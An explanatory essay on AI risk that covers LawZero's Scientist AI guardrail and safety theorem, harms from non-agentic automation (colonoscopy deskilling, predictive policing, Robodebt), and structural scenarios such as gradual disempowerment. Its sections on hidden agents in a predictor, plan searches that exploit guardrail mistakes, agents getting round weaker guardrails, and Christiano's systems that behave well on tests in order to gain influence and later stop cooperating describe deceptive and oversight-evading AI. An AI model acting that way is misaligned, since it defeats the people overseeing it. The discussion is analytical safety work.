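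$$\Delta = \big[\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{stay silent})\big]_+$$

Here *c* is the context, and the plus sign means a reduction in risk counts as zero. If the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent when the system stays silent and 1 per cent when it answers, the log-odds are −6.91 and −4.60, so the excess is about 2.3. With a threshold of 1, the system withholds the answer.

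A threshold of 1 lets an answer multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7. A 0.1 per cent chance of harm can then rise to about 0.27 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance to about 23 per cent. The same threshold therefore allows a much larger absolute increase in situations that are already dangerous.

Small increases can also add up. If ten answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.5, the guardrail would allow all ten, yet together they could raise the chance of harm from 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate assumption that the total risk would stay acceptable if the guardrail used the exact posterior. They also assume that silence is safe, which would be wrong in a hospital that relied on the system to warn about drug interactions.

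The guardrail chooses between outcomes, but it follows a rule that people have written and can inspect. The designers still have to choose *H*, and Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a less perfect definition is enough here, because nothing trains the Predictor to find gaps in it.

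### What does the safety theorem prove?

A Predictor that computed the exact posterior would have no goal of influencing the future, but training produces only approximations. An approximate Predictor might underestimate harm in exactly the cases where the guardrail would have to fail for a harmful plan to succeed. LawZero's July 2026 paper proves an upper bound on the probability that training produces such a Predictor.

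The theorem counts a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a chosen limit, compared with permanent silence. It then sorts Predictors into bands by loss, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network starts with random weights, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, for the Predictor $Q_t$ at any training step *t*,

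$$\Pr(Q_t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C \cdot R$$

The bound holds because the overall chance of a dangerous Predictor is an average of the dangerous shares in all the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band. None of those shares can exceed *CR*, so the average can't either. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The hard part is showing that *R* and *C* are small, and nobody has measured either. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if its guardrail misjudges 100 important replies to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, only one in $10^{20{,}000}$ makes all 10,000 of them.

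Bengio and colleagues present this as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so enormous almost entirely because the illustration does. The bank's scoring tool misjudged every self-employed applicant for one reason, and a Predictor could likewise make all 10,000 errors because of one mistaken belief, such as that constant reassurance never harms anyone. The share of dangerous Predictors might then be closer to one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can break down if harmful errors coincide with kinds of error that barely affect the loss.

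The case for a small *C* rests on consequence-invariance. Training gets no direct signal about which Predictors are dangerous, so it could favour dangerous ones only by accident. This is a good reason to expect less trouble than from reinforcement learning, but the size of any accidental effect is still unknown.

Another worry is that the posterior itself might give weight to an explanation of the data that contains a hidden agent. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues replied that such explanations would be longer than honest ones, and that every ten extra bits of description cut the prior probability by a factor of 1,024. They added that this threat needs more research.

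The theorem does not cover harm from isolated honest mistakes, misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or groups of interacting Predictors. It also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so if the data contain no hint that a chemical is poisonous, even a perfect approximation of the posterior will miss the danger. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

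The paper reports no experiments. It suggests training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. The one experimental study on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 tests whether existing language models detect when researchers disturb their internal activations, and doesn't test the Predictor. For now, the case for the Scientist AI consists of arguments about a design, without results from a working system.

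### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose many depositors trust a system that forecasts the chance that their bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 50 per cent or lower, they stay calm and the bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If it is higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90 per cent. A forecast of either 5 or 90 per cent would therefore be correct once depositors had seen it.

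A forecast *q* is consistent with its own effects if

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \operatorname{do}(\text{release } q)\big)$$

where "do" marks an action taken in the world, as opposed to a fact observed about it. Some questions have no consistent answer. If drivers all avoid a road when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is above 50 per cent, and all use it otherwise, then every forecast may turn out badly wrong.

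A system rewarded for accuracy after release could learn to make its own forecasts come true. LawZero compares this to a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the match. Consequence-invariance removes that incentive, but if forecasts of 5 and 90 per cent would each prove accurate once released, something still has to choose between them. In the 2026 design, the scaffold chooses by a written rule, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted chance of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the answer that commits least about the future. If no answer would prove accurate once released, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

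The 2025 paper suggests instead asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. The system then can't choose between self-fulfilling answers, but the depositors receive a forecast about a world in which they haven't read it. The training method has a related difficulty. It relies on questions about what would happen if the Predictor gave various answers, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate replies is an open problem.

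A system like the Predictor can have large effects without having goals, and whoever writes the rule for choosing between forecasts has some power over events.

### Dangerous plans from a system without goals

*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* raises a different problem. Someone might ask the Predictor how to cure cancer and receive a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. Carrying out those steps could be dangerous even if the Predictor has no goals of its own.

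Instrumental convergence applies to plans as well as to agents. Suppose a user asks how to achieve a goal, and a program generates thousands of plans, uses the Predictor to estimate each one's chance of success, and keeps the best. A plan that secures more money and computers, and stops anyone from interfering, may well score higher than one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues accepted in 2025 that asking for action plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals even without a reward.

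A guardrail would help, but a search through many plans can find its mistakes. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is catastrophic but wrongly rated safe. Someone who looks at ten plans will almost certainly not see one. A program that generates ten million will produce about a hundred, and if ruthless plans are also more likely to succeed, it will tend to rank them near the top. The 2025 paper proposes extra caution when the Predictor is uncertain, which helps only if the Predictor is uncertain about the plans the guardrail misjudges.

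The danger also depends on what people ask for. If they ask for a molecule that shrinks a tumour, a bad answer might poison the patient, but it would be extremely hard to take over a laboratory with a molecule. If they ask for a computer program or a ten-year strategy, the answer can include almost anything. Narrow questions therefore preserve much of the safety that Karnofsky hoped for, but they leave people with more of the work.

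### Could someone turn it into an agent?

A few lines of software might be enough to turn an AI without goals of its own into an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask the AI what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, and add the result to the next question. Bengio and colleagues describe this procedure in their 2025 paper and warn that a user might set it up intentionally or by accident.

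For this reason, Fornasiere and colleagues want developers to restrict access to the system. They are optimistic that a public version could be safe if users could ask questions only in the form reserved for facts, and couldn't ask about the behaviour of agents. The ban on questions about agents would rule out asking what an expert chemist would do to make a drug, but also many ordinary questions in economics, history and law, which are about how people behave. Anyone who stole the weights could also remove both limits.

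LawZero is itself working on agents that use the Predictor. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio on a podcast in April 2026, says Bengio believes the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The theorem published that summer doesn't cover such agents.

The design would still be useful. If LawZero succeeded, an agent's goals would be in software that people could audit, much as a language agent's are in its files, but the model underneath would have no competing goals. Hidden goals would then be less of a concern, though badly chosen ones would still be a problem. If the bank told an agent built on an honest Predictor to minimise recorded defaults, the agent could still offer payment holidays in month eleven.

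### Could it keep up with AI agents?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also argues that a system that can't explore will always be behind systems that can, partly because scientists often have to intervene to find out what causes what. Observing that two things occur together doesn't show which causes the other, or whether something else causes both.

That is true, but a scientist can intervene and a separate system can analyse the result. The training data would include records of past experiments. Causes also normally come before their effects, which rules out many explanations. Bengio and colleagues also propose that the system suggest new experiments, chosen for how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty between competing theories. People would carry them out and add the results to the data. In the 2026 design, the scaffold could also search databases and run simulations.

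Speed and cost are the more serious problems. Waiting for people to run each experiment is slower than letting an agent do it. The full design also calls for training a Predictor from scratch on rewritten data, because one that started from an existing language model might inherit the human goals that model had learned to imitate. Wiblin reports that critics worry the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading AI models are improving so fast and are so expensive to match.

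The Scientist AI might still be useful if other companies kept selling agents. LawZero wants it to check agents' proposed actions and block those that are too risky, so it wouldn't have to attract customers away from agents. But in 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, or the agent may find ways round it. Their short-term plan is therefore to adapt existing language models as guardrails. This could happen much sooner, but those models come from the kind of training that LawZero wants to avoid.

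### Which risks would remain?

The income error could happen even if the Predictor worked as intended. If the rewritten data recorded the faulty figure as a claim on a form, the Predictor might detect that it didn't match the applicant's tax records. If the data recorded it as a direct measurement, the Predictor would have much less basis for discounting it. The resulting score would be wrong without any intent to deceive, and the guardrail would probably make the same mistake because it depends on the same Predictor.

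The credit squeeze could happen without any mistake. When the large employer closed, an honest Predictor would give every lender in the region a correct forecast that defaults were about to rise. Each forecast might add very little to the chance of a squeeze, so every bank's guardrail would allow it. A guardrail that covered the whole region might detect the danger, but someone would have to run it, give it data from competing banks, and have the authority to withhold forecasts that banks had paid for.

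People could also still misuse the system, particularly those who controlled it. As LawZero says, the Predictor can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle but doesn't care about the principle. A government could define *H* as its own fall and use an accurate Predictor to find out which of its critics were most likely to cause it.

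## How do AI tools and automation cause harm when the AI pursues nothing?

A system with no goals can still cause harm when people act on its wrong answers. The amount of harm depends largely on the people and organisations that use the system, so tests of the system alone can miss that harm. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals record what doctors find with and without AI help.

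### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence points the other way. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) reports that having an AI system explain itself doesn't reliably stop people from relying on it too much.

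Doctors might also get worse at working without the tool. The best-studied case is colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks anything on the screen that looks like a growth. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial with 795 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1 per cent of patients when they used the software and 46.6 per cent when they didn't.

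*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who had started using AI software in colonoscopies. In the three months before four centres introduced the software, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

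A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill overall. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent after its removal. This final rate wasn't significantly different from the first once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26 and 29 per cent throughout. Six of the 13 doctors got worse between the first phase and the last, five got better and two stayed about the same.

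Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. Their trial might also have missed a modest effect, since some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

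Even a real loss could be worth accepting. If the Danish gain of 12.5 percentage points and the Polish loss of 6 both applied to one clinic, it would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI for at least a third of its patients. This estimate is rough because the Danish and Polish patients differed. The loss would matter most in a clinic that had the software for only a few patients, or during a long breakdown.

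Nobody would have predicted any of this by looking for the detection software's goals, because it has none. Psychologists studied over-reliance on automation long before language models existed, and their work is a much better guide to what doctors will do.

### Why patrols can keep returning to the same district

Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, and the city has one officer to patrol them. Each morning a program picks a district at random, in proportion to the crimes already on record there. If the officer sees a crime, the program adds it to that district's record. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this as an urn containing one coloured ball for each recorded crime.

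Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the number of recorded crimes in each district, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chance that an officer who goes there sees one. The chance that the next recorded crime comes from A is

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

When crime is equal, the λs cancel and only the past records matter. Suppose A starts with three records and B with one, by luck. The next record has a 75 per cent chance of coming from A, which would raise A's share of the records to 80 per cent. Otherwise, A's share falls to 60 per cent. On average the share stays at 75 per cent, so it has no tendency to return to the correct figure of 50 per cent.

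In the long run A's share settles at a random value, and the starting records determine how likely each value is. If A starts with three records against one, it ends up with more than half the patrols seven times in eight, and more than nine-tenths about one time in four. If A had started with thirty records against ten, the final split would usually be fairly close to 75 to 25, so a longer history makes an early accident harder to undo.

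A small real difference between the districts has an even stronger effect. If an officer sees a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, the patrols should split about 48 to 52. Instead, B's slight advantage compounds until the program sends every patrol there.

These results assume that officers record crime accurately wherever they go. Including crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on patrols, reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with data from Oakland, California, dividing patrols between the two districts with the most recorded crime. The top district should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but when the model learned only from crimes that patrols discovered, it sent all of them there. The researchers found similar problems in a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program. They didn't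 study a police force at work, where a commander might notice the pattern and overrule the program.

Lenders face a similar difficulty, because a bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. If the income error made the scoring tool reject every self-employed applicant, the bank would have no repayments to show that the tool was wrong.

Asking what the program predicts would have helped. PredPol forecasts where crime will be recorded, which is a proxy for where it happens, and alignment researchers are used to looking for gaps between a proxy and what it stands for. But the program has no goal of increasing recorded crime in district B, so searching it for one would turn up nothing. The harm comes from the feedback loop between its forecasts and its data. Großmann warns against calling the result misaligned just because nobody intended it. If every harmful outcome counts as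 evidence of misalignment, the word no longer explains why anything went wrong.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran Robodebt, an automated scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on what they had earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often covered a whole year. If the person didn't supply payslips, the program spread the recorded income evenly over the period.

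Suppose someone earned $26,000 in six months, then lost their job and lived on benefits for the next six months. The program would spread those earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, counting $1,000 of income in each one, even when the person was unemployed. The government could then demand repayment of benefits they had been fully entitled to.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

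Robodebt compared two sets of records and did some division, which isn't AI in the modern sense. It was so harmful because the government had largely stopped having staff check the results and left people to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down a government in January 2021, the tax authority did use a machine learning model, trained on past cases, to select claims for inspection. But much of the damage came about because officials would demand back a family's whole benefit over small errors.

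The fault in Robodebt wasn't hard to find. Government lawyers raised doubts about income averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income didn't prove a debt. Carney's ruling applied only to that case, and the department neither appealed nor stopped the scheme. Asking about the program's goals would have added nothing to what the lawyers and Carney already knew.

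Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, expect newer AI systems to make such decisions harder to contest. A court can cross-examine an official, but nobody can yet confirm that the reasoning a language model displays is what produced its answer. One system can also decide millions of cases, far more than people can review, and trade secrets may keep investigators from examining it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that human officials can be opaque too. Robodebt went on for years although anyone could follow its arithmetic, so better explanations wouldn't be enough unless somebody also had the power to stop the scheme and was willing to use it.

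### What changes when everyone uses the same model?

Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse only one good applicant in 100,000. If the banks use the same model and the same data, they will all refuse the same one in ten. Testing any single bank wouldn't reveal the difference, because its error rate would be the same in both cases.

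The same arithmetic applies to advice. If three advisers are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If all three repeat what one model told them, and that model is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only 80 per cent of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that public debate could lose the benefit of independent views as journalists, politicians and voters come to rely on a few similar models. They cite a study in which language models produced a narrower range of ideas than people did.

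People have never formed their opinions independently, since they watch the same news and talk to one another. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that AI systems differ from newspapers because rivals can publicly correct a newspaper, whereas conversations with an AI system are private and take place throughout the day. They accept that AI companies have a commercial reason to make models more original, at least for scientific research, but they expect the problem to persist where organisations prefer safe and consistent answers, for example in law, finance and government.

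Shared failures in ordinary software have already caused serious harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The failure was obvious, and engineers quickly found the cause. If a shared lending model wrongly refused the same people everywhere, the error would be harder to notice, because each bank would see only some ordinary refusals. So far there is much less evidence of serious harm from shared errors in AI models, and the argument rests mainly on the arithmetic.

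Knowing whether a model has goals would matter if its copies might work together, as the agents did in the Hugging Face attack. It wouldn't help with copies that make the same mistake without working together. Finding those shared mistakes requires comparing decisions across institutions.

### When complaints become almost free to write

Writing a complaint or an appeal used to take enough effort that public offices could usually deal with the number they received. Determined people could still overwhelm them without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many public records requests that officials in places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to take staff away from running elections. With AI, sending large numbers of requests takes much less effort, and the people who do so may not intend to disrupt anything.

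*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 possible cases of such flooding from 11 jurisdictions. Some German social courts, for instance, had 55 per cent more cases in 2025 than the year before, and largely attributed the increase to claims written with AI. In Britain, complaints to the housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025 (Сизов, 2026, *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*).

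The letters are also getting longer. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Guardian* report, quotes an association of British local government lawyers as saying that most complaints are now ten times as long as before. The longest known complaint ran to about 200 pages. Some cite foreign court cases that don't apply in Britain, but staff still have to read these complaints in case they contain a real grievance.

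A fairly small increase in letters can create a backlog that keeps growing. An office that can answer 100 letters a week will keep up if it receives 95. If it receives 110, the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 520 after a year. If the letters also take twice as long to read, the office can answer only 50 a week, and the backlog after a year is over 3,000.

These figures don't prove that AI caused the surges, and Schmitz and colleagues describe their cases only as potential ones. Some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT. Others are small. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5 per cent above its previous peak. Some of the new complaints are probably a sign of progress, because they come from people with good claims who would once have given up.

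Improving the AI's alignment with its user wouldn't solve this problem and could make it worse. An assistant that helps a tenant write a thorough complaint does what the tenant wants, and a better assistant would help more tenants write more thorough complaints. The harm comes from all the complaints combined, and no single assistant has access to information about that total.

Schmitz and colleagues think that governments' responses will probably stop most cases of flooding, but the fastest responses, such as fees, also keep out people who have good claims but little money. Some British offices now limit the length of complaints, and Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, software that sorts letters this way in effect determines who gets a hearing, so its mistakes can silence people. The same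 software might also sort complaints about itself.

### Losing the ability to notice mistakes

Organisations also rely on complaints, appeals and experienced staff to find out that something has gone wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that the most serious failures of AI systems in use are those that weaken this ability to detect problems. Their paper offers a framework but no new data.

Suppose a caseworker checks 20 AI-drafted decisions a week, and one draft in 1,000 contains a serious mistake. On average, the caseworker will see one every 50 weeks. After many months of checking drafts without serious mistakes, most people would start to skim. A person still approves every decision, so the organisation's records look the same as when that person read each draft carefully. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much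 they should. This gap may stay hidden until the system makes a serious mistake.

Doubts can also disappear as information moves through an organisation. An AI system might rate an applicant as slightly more likely than not to repay a loan, a clerk might record this as "acceptable risk", and a manager might read only the clerk's summary. Kasneci and Kasneci call this "uncertainty laundering". Nobody has lied, but the manager doesn't know how weak the evidence was.

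General-purpose models can add to the problem. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, points out that people who built a narrow AI system had to decide exactly what it should do, find suitable data and measure the results. That work also gave inspectors something to examine. A police force can now use a general model without doing any of that work, and safety checks become an optional step after the system is in use.

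The study of AI goals and the study of ordinary error overlap most here, because catching either kind of failure requires somebody who can check the work. A deceptive agent would try to hide its mistakes, whereas the caseworker's system does not, but an organisation whose staff have stopped reading the drafts would struggle to catch the mistakes of either. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues similarly argue that governments will need working institutions to deal with more dangerous AI later.

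### Are these harms local and correctable?

One natural reply is that people eventually notice such harms and fix them, and much of the evidence supports this. The Norwegian doctors' skills held up after they stopped using AI, and the Australian government ended Robodebt and repaid money. Ensign and colleagues also found a simple repair for the policing model. If the program sends officers to district A 90 per cent of the time, it should ignore 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there and only 10 per cent of those in B. In their simulations, this brought the patrols close to the correct split.

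Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that societies adapted to the printing press and the internet without anyone planning it, but argue that AI is advancing too quickly for institutions to adjust in the same way. That may be true, but Robodebt, the best-documented case here, took years to stop even though its method was simple and barely changed, so speed did not cause the delay.

The cases suggest more specific reasons why correction fails. Sometimes the decision prevents anyone from collecting the evidence against it. For example, a bank that rejects people who would have repaid their loans never sees them repay. More data on approved borrowers doesn't reveal the mistake, so the bank has to lend to some people whom the model would reject. Correction can also fail when people notice the mistake but those with the power to stop it don't want to. In the case of Robodebt, the government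 expected the scheme to save money, and victims mostly had to challenge their debts one at a time.

An AI system's faults are also harder to correct when there is nothing to compare the system with. A doctor who works without AI can show a hospital what its software misses, and a second bank can show that the first is turning away good customers. Such comparisons become rare if every bank buys the same model and every doctor learns with the same software. Even after people find a fault, switching the system off may then be impractical because few people can still do the work without it.

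None of these systems resisted correction, as a capable agent with the wrong goal might, although the department that ran Robodebt did. A defender of the agent picture could fairly say that a court eventually overruled the department, and that courts may not be able to overrule a superintelligence. Großmann objects that we can't always tell in advance which harms will stay small, since small changes can interact and push a society past a threshold. But that possibility doesn't make any particular harm likely to grow into a catastrophe. To do so, the failures would have to spread from one institution to others and disable the courts, rivals and skilled workers that have usually corrected them.

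## Can economic and political structures turn ordinary AI use into catastrophe?

Ordinary AI failures could add up to a catastrophe if something pushed many institutions in the same direction at once and kept them from turning back. Several researchers think competition could do this, even among people who mean well and use AI systems that work as intended.

### What "accident" and "misuse" leave out

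By 2019, people writing about AI policy usually divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm. One of their examples is the European railways of 1914, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. Their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped turn a crisis into the First World War.

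Zwetsloot and Dafoe's other main example is an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off its emergency braking because they worried that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. A better vision system wouldn't have relieved the pressure on the engineers. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to find out why the slope was so steep than what set it off. Similarly, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the danger would have been much the same if one person had behaved differently.

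The computer scientist David Krueger made a stronger claim in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as it is with climate change. He thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and "misuse" suggests a villain. He expects something in between, with people knowingly accepting some danger to everyone for a large personal benefit. Shah replied that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, and that it is rather the word "structural" that seems to free everyone from blame. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers only need to be more careful.

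Structural causes overlap with other causes, so it is hard to test how much of the risk is structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at any risk and points out that the Uber crash involved both poor judgement and bad incentives. Competition can also contribute to an agentic risk, for example by leading a company to release an agent before testing it properly. So it is better to ask how much a particular risk would shrink if the incentives changed.

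### Getting what we can measure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways in which widespread AI use could end badly. The first arises because trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. An AI system can try thousands of messages to find out which ones persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but it can't use the same method to help that person decide whether the candidate deserves the vote. Similarly, a police force can measure reported crimes more easily than crimes it has prevented.

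As AI systems improve, they increasingly advance goals that are easy to measure more than goals that are not. People notice some of the problems and choose better measures, but this work eventually becomes too complicated for them, so they hand it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, since most of them are getting richer. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

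In Christiano's other story, training produces some systems that seek influence. They pass their tests because behaving well helps them gain influence. Once people can no longer manage without them, they stop cooperating, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack.

Christiano presented both stories as what happens if people fail to make AI systems do what their users intend, though readers often cite the first as an example of catastrophe without misaligned agents. The systems in the first story pursue proxies very skilfully, much as the bank's rescheduling agent did. Carl Shulman, another researcher, commented that the story's wording misled readers into thinking no force would be involved. By that stage armies would be automated, so AI systems in conflict with people would have military power that people couldn't overcome.

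### An economy that no longer needs human companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch tried to describe a process that doesn't depend on any particular system going wrong. In the scenario, companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other faster than people can follow, and together they come to cover mining, construction, power and manufacturing. Critch calls this network a "production web" because it can eventually operate without anything from companies outside it.

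The web of companies sells people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to show a court that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people agree that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down the companies' well-defended facilities. Production then gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells this story three times, with the same ending each time. In the second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind.

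Critch argues that competitive pressure produces the same result no matter who carries out each step. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than keeping just one friend away from the restaurant.

One objection is that an automated company could be perfectly aligned with its shareholders and still compete. It could join the same network, produce just as efficiently and pay its profits to people, who could spend them on clean water. Competition between producers doesn't by itself determine what the owners do with the money.

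Part of Critch's explanation is that the companies' real objectives are opaque and were shaped by whatever made them productive early on. That is an alignment failure, though spread across many companies. A purely structural explanation would have to be that companies that pay their owners lose to companies that don't. If two equally large companies earn 20 per cent a year, and one reinvests everything while the other pays out half, the first will be nearly six times as large as the second after twenty years. But the owners of the smaller company will also be much richer than when they started. They lose everything only if the larger company can take their land, energy or legal protection, and the arithmetic doesn't show that it can.

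### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people might lose these protections. It describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. People influence these systems deliberately, through votes, strikes and boycotts, but also without trying, because the systems have always needed people to run them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a society without it.

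Companies supply what people want largely because people have wages to spend. Labour has received around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. If AI systems can do nearly all mental work more cheaply, displaced workers have fewer other jobs to move to, and a strike no longer stops production. People might still live well for a long time on investments or state payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and contrast it with absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford food, land or energy because automated businesses outbid them.

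States need soldiers, officials and taxpayers. Even a dictator needs the police to cooperate, and individual officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state with countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison has limits, since Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before the oil arrived, but those institutions also relied on people to staff them.

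The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people read, an idea could spread because it suits those systems. Kulveit and colleagues give an example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. People posted the conversations online, where they became training data, and later models from other companies could easily slip into the same character. This shows that a pattern can pass from model to model without anyone intending it, but it did little harm and is far from a culture that works against people.

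Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one system to protect people from the others moves the problem to that system. If a government taxed automated companies and supported everyone who had lost their job, for example, people would depend on a state that depended less on them. Companies that gain from automation would also have more money to spend on influencing that state, as tobacco companies did for decades.

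### When tax revenue moves from wages to AI

To assess the argument about the state, suppose a country taxes wages at 30 per cent and income from capital at 20 per cent. After AI has replaced most workers, national income has tripled but total wages have halved.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income from capital, including AI | 40 | 270 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 54 |
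| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 14% |

People needn't be poorer, even though their wages after tax have fallen from 42 to 21. The government can pay them the missing 21 and still have 42 left for everything else, up from 26.

The government now has less financial reason to look after its workers. A training programme that costs 0.8 and raises all wages by 5 per cent used to pay for itself by bringing in 0.9 in extra tax. It now brings in only 0.45. If half the workers went on strike, the lost wage tax alone would once have cut government revenue by 35 per cent, but would now cut it by 7 per cent. The government could also cancel the payments without losing any revenue.

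A government that needs its citizens' work less because of AI might never want to stop serving them. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom do little paid work, because pensioners vote and other people care about them. Needing less work from citizens weakens one reason for serving them, but the other reasons may or may not weaken too.

### What would early evidence look like?

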